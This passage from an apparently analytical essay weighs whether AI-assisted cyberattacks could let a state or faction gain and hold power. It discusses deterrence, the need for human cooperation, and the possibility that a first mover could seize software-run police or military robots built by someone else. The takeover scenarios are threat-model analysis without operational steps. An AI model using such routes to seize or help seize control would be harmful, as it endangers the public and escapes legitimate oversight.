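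The victim can also hit back. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, which could tempt a state to attack in the belief that it won't be identified. But a government that wants concessions has to say what it wants, which tells the victim whom to blame. A nuclear-armed victim would probably still have its missiles even if the attack shut down its power grid, and most large states could respond with sanctions or conventional forces. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure as a route to "subnuclear dominance", which leaves nuclear deterrence in place. Complete control over rivals would require more, such as AI that could find every hidden missile launcher or submarine.

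### Holding on to power

A faction that shut down a capital's telephones for a week would still have to collect taxes, guard buildings, deal with crowds and make arrests after the telephones came back. Hacking can't do this work, so the faction would need people, and each of them could refuse or change sides.

Forethought answers that AI and robots could eventually do this work, so the group would not need much cooperation. No country can yet police itself with machines, and a cyber lead would give a faction far less before such machines exist than afterwards. By the time they do exist, defenders may have hardened many of today's systems. But the police and military robots would themselves run on software, and if governments deployed them as carelessly as they have deployed some other systems, a first mover might be able to take over a force that somebody else had built.
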